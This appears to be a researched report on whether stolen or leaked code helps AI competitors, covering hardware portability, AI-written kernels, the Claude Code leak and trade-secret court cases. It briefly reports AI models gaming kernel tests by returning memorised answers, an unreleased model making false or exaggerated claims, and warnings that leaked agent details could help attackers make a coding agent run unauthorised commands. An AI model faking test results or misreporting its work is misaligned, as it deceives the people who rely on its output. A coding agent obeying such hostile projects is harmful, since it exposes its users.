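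DeepSeek had its own code, the people who wrote it and the chip maker's help, so a thief would probably have done no better. Besides problems with the code, Slashdot's *Dodgy Huawei Chips Nearly Sunk DeepSeek's Next-Gen R2 Model* mentions unstable chips and slow links, which better code can only partly make up for.

Since then, DeepSeek has made a lot of progress on inference. *DeepSeek-V4* reports that its method of overlapping communication with computation works on both Nvidia and Ascend chips and speeds up general inference by 1.5 to 1.73 times. On September 30, 2026, DeepSeek released Ascend support for several of its kernel libraries (Shan and Patel, *The Huawei-DeepSeek Symbiosis*, 2026). In December it published the inference code it uses to run DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash on Ascend, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* (2026). Because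 DeepSeek has made this know-how public, nobody needs to steal it any more.

Progress on training is less clear. James (2026), in *Huawei-led team claims it post-trained DeepSeek's 1.6-trillion-parameter model*, cites the Shenzhen government as saying that the team post-trained the model on a cluster of 1,000 Ascend chips. Post-training is further training of an existing model and takes far less computing than pretraining. Feng (2026), in *Huawei chips refine DeepSeek model in leap for China's AI self-reliance*, wrote in June that Chinese chip makers were still struggling with training. DeepSeek reportedly plans to train its V5 model on Huawei's Ascend 950 in 2027 (Li, 2026, *DeepSeek V5 reportedly targets Huawei Ascend 950 training in 2027*). If that works, it will be much stronger evidence that a developer can move a frontier training run away from Nvidia.

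### Moves to AMD, Intel and newer Nvidia chips

Other companies have pretrained models on hardware from Nvidia's rivals, but usually with the chip maker's help. Zyphra worked with IBM and AMD on *Training Foundation Models on a Full-Stack AMD Platform* (2025), which describes the first large pretraining study of a mixture-of-experts model on AMD hardware alone. The team chose the 8.3-billion-parameter model's layer dimensions to suit AMD's MI300X chip. A stolen model design may suit its developer's chips in the same way and run slowly on others.

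Intel's engineers trained models on up to 12,288 Intel processors in the Aurora supercomputer. Vooturi, Kalamkar and colleagues (2026) report in *Scalable Pretraining of Large Mixture of Experts Language Models* that custom kernels and a new way of dividing the optimizer's work made training up to 1.71 times as fast. A thief who buys chips openly might get similar help from the chipmaker's engineers, but could hardly show them the stolen code.

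Moving to newer Nvidia chips is easier, because Nvidia updates its free training library, Megatron Core. *Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core* (2026) reports training DeepSeek-V3 at 368 trillion operations a second per H100 and 1,048 trillion per GB200. The GB200 was 2.8 times as fast, although its theoretical speed is only about 2.25 times as high. A thief whose stolen code was built on Megatron Core could get much of the improvement by updating the library.

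Google's TPUs are further from Nvidia's chips in design. They do most of their arithmetic in a systolic array, a grid of multipliers that pass numbers to their neighbours, so CUDA kernels are of no direct use on them.

### Kernels written by AI

AI systems can now do a lot of the rewriting. Meta tested the KernelEvolve system on 160 standard operations for each of three types of chip, and all 480 kernels gave correct results. Meta says the system cuts development time from weeks to hours. Its kernels run up to 17 times as fast as ordinary PyTorch code, which is much easier to beat than an expert's kernel.

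One of the three chips is Meta's own, and public training data contains little about it, so Meta gave the system a library of internal documentation. A thief who wanted to move code to an unusual chip would need such documentation as well as the code.

AI agents look less capable when their kernels are compared with the best human work. In *FlashInfer-Bench* (January 2026), agents' kernels ran at less than half the speed of the best available ones on most workloads for three of the kernel types tested. Newer models would probably do better. The Shenzhen team's agent made 14 simple operations 2.06 times as fast on average, and one of them 11.9 times as fast, but it made the most time-consuming kernel, part of DeepSeek's attention, at most 1.24 times as fast. The biggest gains came where the original code was poor.

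Correctness results also need careful checking. *LLM4LLM* (2026) warns that models sometimes write kernels that return memorised test answers or skip the intended calculation. For *CuTeGen* (2026), the researchers inspected every kernel by hand and excluded speedups that came from using less precise numbers.

A thief can compare each new kernel with the original, but the test has to allow for rounding, so a kernel that is slightly too imprecise could pass and still ruin a long run, as small differences did in the VeXact experiment.

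I think AI has weakened hardware lock-in a lot for individual kernels but much less for whole training runs. In the Shenzhen team's profile, communication took 52% of the chips' combined kernel and communication time. If none of it overlapped with computation, even infinitely fast kernels would have slightly less than doubled the speed. AI also can't make an unreliable chip reliable, though it may help engineers work around the faults.

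### Which parts of a stolen stack survive

| Part | On another maker's chips |
|---|---|
| Data filters and mixing proportions | Work unchanged |
| Learning-rate schedule | Mostly works, but may need adjusting if memory limits force a different batch size |
| Recovery logic | The rules still apply, but error codes and time limits need replacing |
| Division of the model among chips | Somebody has to choose it again |
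| Communication code and kernels | Mostly need rewriting |

ByteDance's rule of removing a whole group of suspicious machines, for example, doesn't depend on who made the chips, but the code that recognises a CUDA error is specific to Nvidia's.

Ideas in a kernel can be useful on other hardware even when the code won't run there. FlashAttention-4 describes starting the longest pieces of work first so that no processor finishes long after the others, and reports that this helps on any chip. DeepSeek's formula for hiding communication also applies to any chip whose speed and links the thief knows.

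Code rewritten for other hardware can easily lose some properties of the original. DeepSeek designed its V4 kernels to give bit-for-bit identical results in training and inference. A thief who replaced those kernels would have to restore that property or risk the mismatch between training and inference that VeXact was built to avoid.

If a thief's hardware differs from the developer's, the difference mainly protects kernels and communication code, and DeepSeek and others already release much code of this kind for free. It does little to protect data rules and training settings, which are the developer's most portable secrets.

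## Accidental leaks of source code and what others built from them

Leaks give a rough idea of what people can do with stolen code and how quickly. Like a thief, strangers who get leaked code are in much the same position of having something its owner never meant to share, without being able to ask the people who wrote it for help. DeepSeek, by contrast, chooses what code to publish and usually explains how to use it. Some of the leaks below were accidents and others began with a theft, but in each case the code spread far beyond the first person who had it.

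### Running the leaked program

The simplest use of leaked code is to run it. In 2003 a German hacker, Axel Gembe, copied the source code of the unfinished video game Half-Life 2 from its developer, Valve. According to Kotaku Australia, he also took enough assets and other files for people to build a working version of the game.

Combine OverWiki's *Development of Half-Life 2*, a history on a fan site, lists about 1,300 maps and a playable game among the stolen files, so some people may only have had to unpack the game rather than build it. Valve released the finished game in November 2004 and sold millions of copies. No commercial rival is known to have come from the leak.

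In February 2004, parts of the source code for Windows 2000 and Windows NT 4.0 appeared online. Mook (2004), in *Windows Source Leak Traces Back to Mainsoft*, counted 30,915 files and traced them to Mainsoft, a company that worked with Microsoft's code. Directions on Microsoft (2004) reported that the files were a small portion of the source code and that Microsoft considered them insufficient to build a running version of Windows.

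In September 2020, somebody posted a much fuller copy of the source code of Windows XP and Windows Server 2003. Within about a week, a hobbyist known as NCommander had compiled most of it. A few parts were missing, including the program that handles logging in, and hobbyists had to take these from an ordinary copy of Windows or write their own. Strangers could therefore build a huge program without Microsoft's help. But the result was only an operating system from the early 2000s that they could already run, much as a thief who reruns a training job gets a model that the developer already has.

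### Finding flaws and learning a design

Someone looking for flaws in a program needs much less than all of its source code. Within days of the 2004 leak, an anonymous poster published a security flaw in Internet Explorer 5 and quoted the leaked lines that contained it. Microsoft said it had already fixed the flaw in a newer version. Using leaked code to find flaws can hurt the owner and its customers, but it doesn't help anyone build a better browser.

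Other people read leaked code to learn how a product works. In January 2023, somebody published about 45 gigabytes of source code from Yandex, the Russian search company. Yandex said it had not been hacked. The files covered most of its services but included hardly any trained models. The most visible users of the code were search marketers, who help websites appear higher in search results. Within days they had published lists of more than 1,900 factors that the code could use to rank pages, although many were out of date.

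A marketer can use such a list immediately. A rival search engine would gain less, because Yandex's ranking also depends on models trained on its users' behaviour. The rival would need its own users, data and computers to train a replacement. No new search engine is known to have come from the leak.

### Why lawful competitors stay away

The companies that could benefit most from leaked code often also take the greatest risk if they download or use it. After Windows source code leaked in 2004, Microsoft's lawyers wrote to people who had downloaded it. The company also placed warnings on file-sharing networks for anyone who searched for the code, according to Redmond Channel Partner's *Microsoft Goes After Source Code Downloaders* (2004).

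Two free software projects could have used the leaked Windows code. Wine lets Windows programs run on Linux, and ReactOS is an operating system designed to run Windows programs and drivers. Both have to imitate Windows closely, including behaviour that Microsoft never documented. But Wine refuses contributions from anyone who has seen Microsoft's source code. In 2006, a ReactOS developer alleged that part of the project's code came from disassembling Windows. The project closed its code to the public for a time and audited it, even though the allegation mainly concerned disassembly, not the leak.

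They were worried about legal taint, the risk that a court will treat a programmer's later work as copied because he has seen the original. Copyright protects the text of a program, not the ideas in it, so anyone may write a different program that does the same job. But a programmer who has read the original will find it hard to prove that a similar passage is his own.

Clean-room rewriting is the usual way around this:

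1. One group studies the original program and writes a description of what it does, without including any of its code.
2. Somebody, often a lawyer, checks that the description contains nothing protected.
3. A second group, which has never seen the original, writes a new program from the description.

This helps against a claim of copyright infringement but may not help against one of trade secret theft, because trade secret law protects the information itself, and the description may contain it.

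Microsoft also gave customers, partners and governments legal access to some of its code, as it noted in its statement on the leak (Microsoft, 2004). A company with a legitimate need could ask for access and avoid the risk of using leaked code.

A thief who works in secret, or in a country where the owner can't sue him, has little reason to worry about taint. So the absence of a Windows clone is weak evidence of how much the code would have been worth to someone willing to use it.

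### How Claude Code got out

The largest recent leak came from Anthropic, whose coding agent, Claude Code, combines a Claude model with a program on the user's computer. Programmers use the word "harness" for every part of such an agent except the model, which is different from an evaluation harness.

Anthropic normally distributes Claude Code in a scrambled form that computers can run but people can hardly read. A source map is a file that translates the scrambled code back into the original so that a company's programmers can trace errors. At the end of March 2026, Anthropic mistakenly included one in version 2.1.88. *Inside Claude Code* credits the discovery to Chaofan Shou, an intern at a blockchain startup who posted the code on X, and puts the leak at over 512,000 lines in 1,900 files.

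In *Anthropic mistakenly leaks its own AI coding tool’s source code*, Nolan (2026) reports that Anthropic blamed "a release packaging issue caused by human error, not a security breach". The company had exposed an early version of the same tool in February 2025.

By the time Anthropic removed the package, people had made more than 40,000 copies on GitHub. Anthropic then sent GitHub takedown notices that affected over 8,100 repositories. Gizchina's *Anthropic Accidentally Leaked Claude Code Source* (2026) reports that these included legitimate copies of Anthropic's own public repository, which the company later acknowledged it had not meant to target. Anthropic withdrew most of the notices within hours, according to Claw Times. IANS's *Anthropic’s Claude Code Leak Exposes Safety Gaps, Offers a Playbook for Rivals* (2026) concludes that the takedowns failed because rewrites kept the design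 public even where the original code was gone.

Strangers also quickly explained the code to one another. *Anthropic Leaks Claude Code, a Literal Blueprint for AI Coding Agents* (Noles, 2026), published on the day of the leak and updated the next day, describes a public copy that soon had guides to the architecture, notes on each subsystem and a tool that lets AI agents search the source. These readers wrote their own documentation from the code, unlike Naur's group B, which had documentation from the original developers and still overlooked the parts that mattered. But describing a program is easier than changing it well, and nobody has checked how accurate the guides were.

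### A rewrite that began with the original

A Python rewrite called Claw Code appeared within hours. Its README, reproduced in *claw code*, describes it as a clean-room rewrite that copies no proprietary source, but also says that the work began with reading the structure of the original. The author directed the whole job through a tool built on OpenAI's Codex, one of Claude Code's main competitors. A separate Rust version followed.

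In a traditional clean room, the people who write the new program have never seen the old one. Claw Code's README describes reading the original and producing working Python with tests in a single session. Claw Code might still avoid copyright infringement if it shares no protected text with the original, but calling it a clean-room rewrite doesn't establish that.

The first version was also far from complete. According to the README, only a basic foundation was working, and something much more capable would come later. That is unsurprising for a few hours' work, given that Claude Opus 4.7 needed 14 hours to rebuild gotree without its source code, and gotree is only about a thirtieth as long.

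Claw Code attracted a lot of attention, but it's hard to say how much. Claw Times found figures of 50,000, 72,000 and 100,000 GitHub stars in the project's own materials. Stars are a kind of bookmark, so they don't show how many people used the program for work.

Rewrites like this could make legal taint less of an obstacle, since a company that wants the design can read a public description or somebody else's rewrite instead of the leaked files. US trade secret law can still apply to a secret that got out by accident, if the person who uses it knows it was leaked that way. But the owner must have taken reasonable measures to protect the secret, which Anthropic might find harder to show after two similar mistakes in 13 months.

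### What readers learned from the code

The leak contained the agent's outer software but no model weights or training code. The software is of no use without a model, but someone with a copy could connect another company's model or pay Anthropic for access to Claude.

The code did contain some exact settings that a general description would leave out. *Inside Claude Code* describes three stages in which Claude Code shortens a conversation that gets too long for the model. Claude Code first cuts old tool outputs. As the conversation approaches the limit, it writes a structured summary of 20,000 tokens. Finally, it compresses the whole conversation and adds back current plans, relevant instructions and recently used files, with up to 5,000 tokens per file.

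The agent also keeps a short index of its memory in the model's context. The index points to notes that the agent opens only when it needs them. Records of earlier sessions stay out of the context, but the agent can search them. Noles expects competitors to care about such details, which he thinks developers learn only from their agents' failures.

The files also contained an unpublished test result. A version of an unreleased model, code-named Capybara, made false or exaggerated claims about 30% of the time, compared with 16.7% for an earlier version. A competitor could learn from this that Anthropic's new model had a problem with honesty, but not how to fix it. The code also contained unfinished features, including an agent that runs constantly in the background and tidies its own memory.

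*The Claude Source Code Leak*, by theinnovationattorney, reports that security researchers warned that details of how Claude Code connects to other software could also help attackers design malicious projects that make the tool run unauthorised commands. As with Internet Explorer, this is a danger to users and doesn't improve a rival's product.

### Had coding agents already converged?

By March 2026, a company that wanted to build a coding agent had plenty of free code to start from. OpenAI had released its Codex agent as open source almost a year earlier, and Google and Mistral also developed their agents in public. The Claude Code leak therefore saved hardly any time for a company that needed only a working agent. It could save time only on whatever Claude Code did better than those agents.

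In *Harness Engineering*, Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues (2026) compared the source code of eleven coding agents as of July 2026, using the leaked version of Claude Code. They had examined eight of the agents in April and kept those copies, so they could see what had changed in the three months after the leak.

The agents were already similar in April. Six of the eight supported the same two standards for adding tools and instructions. Barbaste and colleagues think most of the similarities at that point came from teams independently reaching the same solutions. Anthropic had also published four articles on designing agents between December 2024 and September 2025, and the agents largely follow the advice in those articles.

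Several features spread between April and July:

| Feature | Agents with it in April | Agents with it in July | Increase due to agents new to the study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loads descriptions of tools only when needed | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Has a planning mode that can't change files | 2 | 4 | 0 |
| Uses a language model to approve commands | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Saves restore points during a session | 1 | 3 | 2 |

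Three of the seven additions in the table come from agents that the study didn't cover in April, and those agents may have had the feature for a long time. The other four are real changes, but they don't show that anyone used the leak. A planning mode is visible to every user, and the study describes Codex's way of loading tools as an independent development.

The clearest copying is in hooks, which are points where a user can make the agent run the user's own scripts. OpenAI's Codex adopted Claude Code's exact names for them, and it can also import a user's Claude Code sessions and settings. But users type these names into their own settings files, so OpenAI didn't need the leaked code to learn them. It probably wanted to make switching easy.

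OpenHands, an open-source agent, is a better candidate. It adopted Claude Code's separation of the fixed part of the model's instructions from the part that changes. This saves money because model providers charge less for text they have processed recently. Ordinary users never see the separation, but a programmer could find it by inspecting what Claude Code sends to Anthropic's servers. Barbaste and colleagues don't attribute any of this copying to the leak.

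### How much the outer software is worth

Most of the leaked lines probably have little to do with how well the agent solves problems. Mini-SWE-Agent, which has about 100 lines of code, has a reported score of at least 74% on SWE-bench Verified, a set of software repair tasks. The reported scores for Claude Code and Codex are 72.7% and 69.1%. These scores show that a tiny program can be enough for such tasks, though not which software is best, because the agents used different models and settings. Barbaste and colleagues found that much of the code in the large agents deals with safety, the user interface and connections to other software.

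Better software around the model can still help. Barbaste and colleagues cite an experiment by Lin and others in which an automated system improved a very simple agent. Long-term memory added 5.6 percentage points to the agent's score and better tools added 3.3, while a new set of standing instructions lowered it by 2.3. Claude Code's memory design may therefore have been worth copying, though the experiment also shows that a developer can find such improvements by automated search.

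The version leaked in March also went out of date quickly, so a company that spent the next few months adapting it would have been copying an old product. By July, Anthropic had reached version 2.1.206 of Claude Code. In roughly the same period, OpenAI's Codex grew from 621,000 to about 1.12 million lines, adding almost as much code as the Claude Code leak contained.

Some companies act as if this software has value. In May, Google announced that it would move users from its open-source agent, Gemini CLI, to one whose code is secret. Noles argues that companies that keep such code closed must think it gives them an advantage. Google may have had other reasons, but the change at least suggests that it saw no need to publish its next design just because Anthropic's had become public.

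### No visible change in the market

The leak doesn't seem to have hurt Anthropic's business. In March 2026, the company's revenue was running at about $19 billion a year, including an estimated $2.5 billion from Claude Code, according to The Deep Dive's *Anthropic Suffers Two Data Exposures in Five Days*. Revenue grew by about 144% in the second quarter, immediately after the leak, and by another 47% in the third, to $17 billion, according to a securities filing cited in Fortune's *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter...* (November 2026).

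These figures cover the whole company, and nobody knows how fast it would have grown without the leak. Rivals may have improved their products without taking customers from Anthropic, since the market was growing. Someone who uses a rewritten Claude Code with a Claude model still pays Anthropic for the model, so a successful imitation could have brought in revenue.

Any use of the leak by a closed-source competitor would be hard to detect. Barbaste and colleagues could examine only agents whose source code they could get, which excluded products such as GitHub's Copilot CLI and Cursor's agent. A company that had studied the leak would also have legal reasons not to say so. Public evidence therefore comes mainly from hobbyists and researchers, who have less to lose and often want attention. They also have less money and fewer engineers than a serious competitor.

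### The code offered for sale from Mistral

The closest known case to a public leak of training code involves Mistral, a French developer of language models. In May 2026 a hacking group called TeamPCP offered to sell 450 repositories that it said came from the company. TechRadar's *Hackers threaten to leak Mistral files online* describes about five gigabytes of code for training, fine-tuning, testing and delivering models. The group wanted about $25,000 and threatened to publish everything if nobody bought it.

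Hackread's *TeamPCP Claims Sale of Mistral AI Repositories Amid Mini Shai-Hulud Attack* found no public evidence at the time that the files TeamPCP claimed to be selling came from Mistral's internal systems. Mistral did confirm that attackers had tampered with some of its public software packages. Mistral AI's *TanStack supply chain attack affecting Mistral SDK packages* says the incident involved one developer's device and didn't affect the company's infrastructure. The campaign also hit OpenAI. Notebookcheck reports that OpenAI described its loss as limited credential material from some of its internal code repositories.

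The asking price was only slightly more than the $20,000 or so that developers pay for one simulated website to train agents on. The code may have been worth more than that, but buyers had reasons not to pay its full value. They couldn't be sure that the files were real or complete, and couldn't sue if they weren't. The seller could also sell the same files again. Large developers, which could make the best use of the files, would be taking a serious legal risk for something that might soon be free.

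Mistral code was advertised for sale again on September 17, and Mistral denied any intrusion (Baba Aissa, 2026, *Mistral AI dément un piratage de son code source*). The code closely resembled the material from May (Amir, 2026, *Mistral denies a fresh security breach*). Nobody is known to have trained a model with the code, and no frontier developer's complete training codebase is known to have leaked publicly.

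Even if a training codebase did leak, outsiders might learn little about its value. Anyone with a laptop and access to a model could try the Claude Code rewrites within minutes and see whether they worked, but only an organisation with a large cluster could test leaked training code at full scale. That organisation would have good reasons to keep the results to itself.

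## Court records of theft from self-driving and AI companies

A company that has used a rival's code will rarely admit it, but a court can order it to hand over engineering records and make its staff testify. Court cases could therefore help show whether a serious competitor makes progress with stolen material, which public leaks leave unclear.

Most cases end without establishing what the thief gained, partly because the law doesn't require it. A trade secret is information that is valuable because it is secret and that its owner takes reasonable measures to protect. To convict someone of stealing one under US federal law, prosecutors must prove that the defendant knowingly took it, intended to benefit someone other than the owner, and intended or knew that the theft would injure the owner. They don't have to prove that anyone used the secret or benefited from it.

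### Self-driving cars

Self-driving car companies went to court over stolen files years before language model developers did. They are a useful comparison because their engineers also build large programs around neural networks and improve them through expensive tests whose results they keep private.

| Owner | Material taken or allegedly taken | Public evidence of use | What happened afterwards |
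|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | About 14,000 files, mainly hardware designs | An expert's objections to parts of Uber's software | Uber gave up its self-driving unit in 2020 |
| Tesla | Source code for Autopilot | None | XPeng became a large carmaker |
| Apple | Circuit diagrams and manuals, and in one case source code | None | The FBI arrested two of the three engineers before they could leave for China |
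| WeRide | Source code | The speed of AllRide's progress | AllRide lost the lawsuit in 2020 |

Anthony Levandowski, a leading engineer on Google's self-driving project, copied the Waymo files shortly before he left in January 2016. The project became Waymo later that year, and Uber bought Levandowski's new company, Otto, for a reported $680 million in stock. Waymo said the files included designs for the circuit boards of its lidar, a sensor that measures distances with laser light. Waymo grew suspicious of Uber when a supplier accidentally sent a Waymo employee a drawing of an Uber lidar board that looked much like Waymo's.

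Waymo's lawsuit against Uber went to trial in February 2018 and settled after four days, before the jury reached a verdict. Uber gave Waymo shares worth about $245 million and promised to keep Waymo's confidential information out of its cars, but its chief executive said he didn't believe any trade secrets had reached the company. As part of the settlement, an independent expert examined Uber's software. In November 2019 Uber told investors that the expert had made adverse findings about some of the software's functions, and that it might have to redesign them or pay Waymo for a licence.

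Those findings are the closest the case came to proof of use. But they concerned software, while most of the stolen files described hardware, so engineers who had worked at Google could have brought the methods to Uber from memory.

Uber fell behind, whatever it had obtained. One of its test cars killed a pedestrian in March 2018, and in December 2020 it agreed to hand its self-driving unit to a rival, Aurora, and invest $400 million in that company. Stolen lidar designs could hardly have prevented this, since Uber's test cars already had lidar from an outside supplier and its harder problem was getting its software to drive safely.

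Prosecutors charged Levandowski with 33 counts of trade secret theft. He pleaded guilty to one, and a judge sentenced him to 18 months in prison and ordered him to pay about $756,000 in restitution, according to the Justice Department's *Former Uber Executive Sentenced To 18 Months In Jail*. President Trump pardoned him in January 2021, before he had served any of the prison sentence. The guilty plea covered one file, a status report on the project's goals, its technical challenges and earlier problems the team had overcome. The report contained no code or designs, but a competitor could learn from it which problems were hard and which had solutions, much as a thief could from a developer's experiment logs.

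Guangzhi Cao, an engineer on Tesla's driver-assistance system, Autopilot, joined the Chinese carmaker XPeng in early 2019. He admitted copying Autopilot source code to a personal account but denied giving any of it to XPeng. Tesla sued Cao, and they settled in 2021 without a trial. Tesla did not sue XPeng, which denied any wrongdoing.

XPeng has done well since then, but nobody has shown that Tesla's code contributed to its success. Elon Musk claimed in 2020 that XPeng had an old version of Tesla's software but not the computer it ran on. Even if he was right, XPeng's engineers would have had to adapt the code from Tesla's own chip to the Nvidia chips in their cars. They also added lidar to some models, while Tesla relies on cameras, so they would have had to change how the software detects what is on the road.

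Prosecutors have charged three former engineers from Apple's car project. Xiaolang Zhang, who was moving to XPeng, took plans for a circuit board. FBI agents arrested him at an airport in 2018 as he was about to fly to China, and a judge later sentenced him to 120 days in prison. Agents arrested Jizhong Chen in 2019, shortly before he too was due to fly to China, and said he had more than 2,000 Apple files, including manuals and diagrams. Weibao Wang allegedly took source code. He left for China in 2018, and prosecutors announced charges in 2023. The public has no way of knowing whether his new employer used the code. Any recipient would have got an unfinished design, because Apple cancelled its car in 2024 without selling one.

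### The ten-week argument

WeRide, a self-driving startup, came closer than the others to showing that stolen code had saved a competitor time. It accused its former chief executive and former head of hardware technology of copying its source code and founding a competitor, AllRide. *The Black Box Problem in AI Trade Secret Litigation*, an article by Beck Reed Riden, a law firm that handles such disputes, explains how WeRide made its case without seeing AllRide's code.

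Ten weeks after the former employee's last day at WeRide, AllRide publicly demonstrated advanced driving. WeRide's expert said nobody could have developed these abilities independently in that time. AllRide had also mounted its radar at the front centre of the roof, as WeRide did, while most competitors put it on the bumper or the mirror. The expert testified that WeRide's code would be useful only with the radar in that position. In 2019 the judge found this evidence convincing enough to order a preliminary injunction, which restricts a defendant until the case is over.

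The expert's claim is more relevant here than a count of stolen files because it concerns time saved. If he was right, AllRide, a small company, got WeRide's driving software working in ten weeks or less. But AllRide had WeRide's former chief executive and head of hardware, who already knew the software, so the fast progress can't be credited to the code alone. Naur would have expected code to be most useful to such people, and the same code might have helped a team of strangers much less.

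An injunction also requires less evidence than a final judgment, and a public demonstration can make a system look better than it is. No trial tested the expert's claim. In 2020 the judge ended the case in WeRide's favour because the defendants had destroyed evidence. AllRide isn't known to have become a successful business, so any lead it gained was short-lived.

### What Linwei Ding took from Google

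The best-documented theft from an AI developer involved notes and design documents. Linwei Ding, a software engineer at Google, worked on the software that makes GPUs run efficiently in its supercomputing data centres. From May 2022 to April 2023 he copied internal material to a personal account. According to The Wire China's report on his trial, he copied more than 14,000 pages, and prosecutors said 2,425 of them contained trade secrets.

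The U.S. Department of Justice's indictment sorts the secrets into seven categories. Four concern hardware: Google's own AI chips, the machines that hold them, its GPU machines and a special network card. The other three consist of design documents for the software that manages those chips and the network card. No category mentions source code. A competent team could learn from such documents how Google divides the work of running a cluster, but it would still have to write the software and debug it on thousands of chips.

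According to Bloomberg Law's *Ex-Google Worker Guilty of Stealing AI Tech for Chinese Firm* (2026), prosecutors argued that the documents let Ding "skip huge parts of the design process" for an AI supercomputer. The defence said that more than 160,000 Google employees and contractors could open many of them. The Wire China reports that defence expert Steve Novak thought it "very implausible" that anyone could replicate Google's system, or parts of it, from the 105 documents at issue.

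Both sides could be partly right. A design document can save a team months of choosing between approaches and still leave out most of what the team needs to build the system. But the jury had no practical test of either claim, because nobody had tried to build anything from the documents.

Ding's own company, Shanghai Zhisuan Technology, had two full-time employees and one part-time employee, and planned to sell software for joining thousands of chips into one supercomputer. It had a pitch deck, a list of partners and possible customers, and a demonstration video, which prosecutors said showed technology built by Google. The startup programme MiraclePlus took a 7% stake, for which it normally invested $300,000. That would buy roughly ten high-end AI chips, while the system Ding promised needed tens of thousands.

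Prosecutors presented no evidence that Ding sent the documents to anyone or opened them after uploading them. The judge, Vince Chhabria, found that Ding never used them to build a product and appeared unable to get the company started, according to a defence memo summarised in MLex's *Ex-Google engineer seeks home confinement in trade secrets case* (2026). Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial* quotes the judge calling the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble".

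However, Ding may have intended to use the documents later. He copied them to his own computer in December 2023, less than two weeks before he resigned, according to the Justice Department's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*. FBI agents searched his home the day before he was due to fly to Beijing on a one-way ticket. Nobody can tell how much he would have gained if he had left a few days earlier.

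Some messages shown at the trial record what Chinese companies and investors thought of know-how from Google. In one, a recruiter passed on an employer's worry that Google's engineers may not adapt well elsewhere, because Google builds most of its infrastructure itself and integrates it tightly. A design stolen from such a system would also be hard to use elsewhere, since it assumes that the rest of the system is there. In April 2023, after Ding had copied many of the documents, the investment firm Sinovation Ventures turned down a Beijing startup that he was helping to run. The firm said that the pitch left out many technical points and that it needed more detail about the implementation. Ding may have kept Google's details out of the pitch, so the rejection is weak evidence about the documents themselves.

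Ding also had experience that he didn't need to steal. When the startup's chairman asked about confidentiality before a staff talk on Google's systems, Ding replied that the documents were confidential but that knowledge stopped being confidential once someone left the job. This is legally wrong, because an engineer may not reveal a specific trade secret even from memory. But the knowledge he would bring from his job is roughly what the startup hoped to get by hiring him.

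### Ding's conviction, acquittal and sentence

In January 2026 a jury convicted Ding on seven counts of trade secret theft and seven of economic espionage, which means stealing a trade secret while intending or knowing that this will benefit a foreign government. Chhabria upheld the theft counts in June. MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding loses bid for acquittal, new US trial* (2026) quotes his view that there was "overwhelming evidence" that Ding meant to benefit himself and Zhisuan. In August Chhabria threw out the espionage counts for lack of evidence that Ding meant to help the Chinese government or knew that he would, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026).

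On September 1, Chhabria sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison and ordered him to pay nearly $190,000 in restitution (Miller, 2026, *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*). The punishment is a poor guide to the documents' value, because the prison term depends on what Ding did and intended, and the restitution depends on what Google lost. The same documents might have been worth far more than $190,000 to a large company with its own cluster.

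The Justice Department is appealing the espionage ruling, and Ding is appealing his conviction, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*. In October the US State Department sanctioned Zhisuan and MiraclePlus. ABC News' *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (2026) quotes the department's finding that Zhisuan "knowingly engaged in, or benefitted from" significant theft of trade secrets. That wording could cover a company that took part in a theft but never built anything, so the finding doesn't contradict the judge.

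### The accusation that Xuechen Li copied xAI's codebase

A 2025 lawsuit concerns a much more complete set of code. In its *Complaint* (2025), filed that August, Elon Musk's AI company xAI accuses its former researcher Xuechen Li of trade secret theft, breach of contract and fraud. xAI alleges that Li uploaded its entire codebase to a personal cloud account before he was due to join OpenAI. It also says he admitted the theft in writing with a criminal lawyer present, according to Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Researcher Stole Trade Secrets to Take To OpenAI, Suit Says* (2025).

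If the allegation is true, Li, unlike Ding, had the working code of a company that trains frontier models. OpenAI had the chips, data and staff to use it. The code might still have saved OpenAI little time, because OpenAI already had mature code of its own. Its engineers would probably have learned more from xAI's settings and experimental results than from its training framework.

In September 2025 a judge barred Li from any role at OpenAI until xAI confirmed that he had deleted all its confidential information, and OpenAI withdrew its job offer. At the hearing, Li's lawyer accepted that the judge would issue a restraining order but worried that parts of it could make Li incriminate himself in a possible criminal case, according to Bloomberg Law's *Accused X.AI Code Thief Faces Civil Order, Criminal Probe* (2025). Because the court acted before a competitor could use the code, the case provides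 no evidence of what a strong competitor would do with it.

xAI sued OpenAI separately in September 2025, after eight engineers and executives had left within a few months, nearly all of them for OpenAI. Judge Rita Lin dismissed that suit in February 2026. Courthouse News Service's *OpenAI fends off xAi’s claims of trade secret theft* (2026) quotes her reason: "Mere possession of trade secrets is not sufficient to constitute misappropriation." xAI had given no facts to suggest that OpenAI encouraged the thefts, or that the former employees used any stolen secrets once they worked there. One of them, Jimmy Fraiture, had allegedly copied source code and did join OpenAI. Lin added that xAI might have valid claims against a couple of its former employees, so her ruling didn't clear Li.

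xAI tried again with a new complaint about how OpenAI had recruited Li. In June Lin dismissed it for good. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Again Defeats X.AI Trade Secrets Suit Over Code, Ex-Staff* (2026) reports her view that asking candidates about past projects is a routine part of hiring. If it counted as encouraging theft, employers would risk a lawsuit whenever they asked about somebody's previous work.

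These rulings concern what xAI alleged, not whether its code would have helped OpenAI. They show how much easier it is to acquire know-how lawfully, by hiring people. California courts reject the idea, accepted in some other states, that an employee who moves to a similar job will inevitably use the old employer's secrets. A developer in California can therefore hire a rival's engineers and benefit from their general skill and experience, as long as the engineers don't bring or reveal specific secrets. For such a developer, stolen code adds only what the engineers can't remember or may not say, such as exact settings.

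More recently, on October 9, 2026, authorities arrested an OpenAI engineer accused of hiding a recording device in an executive conference room, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI employee arrested...* (October 2026). OpenAI saw no sign that anyone had accessed its model weights, and Ifeng reported in November that the engineer had pleaded not guilty. An OpenAI engineer could presumably already read much of the company's code. If the accusation is true, the engineer must have expected to hear something that wasn't in the repository, though it could have been business plans rather than technical know-how.

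### Why use is hard to prove in a trained model

An owner has the best chance of proving use when the copied code ends up in a product the owner can examine, as happened in Motorola's case against the radio maker Hytera. Beck Reed Riden describes another case, in which the design software maker Autodesk sued a competitor, ZWCAD, whose products had the same quirks and bugs as Autodesk's. A judge let the case go ahead because two teams are unlikely to make the same odd mistakes independently.

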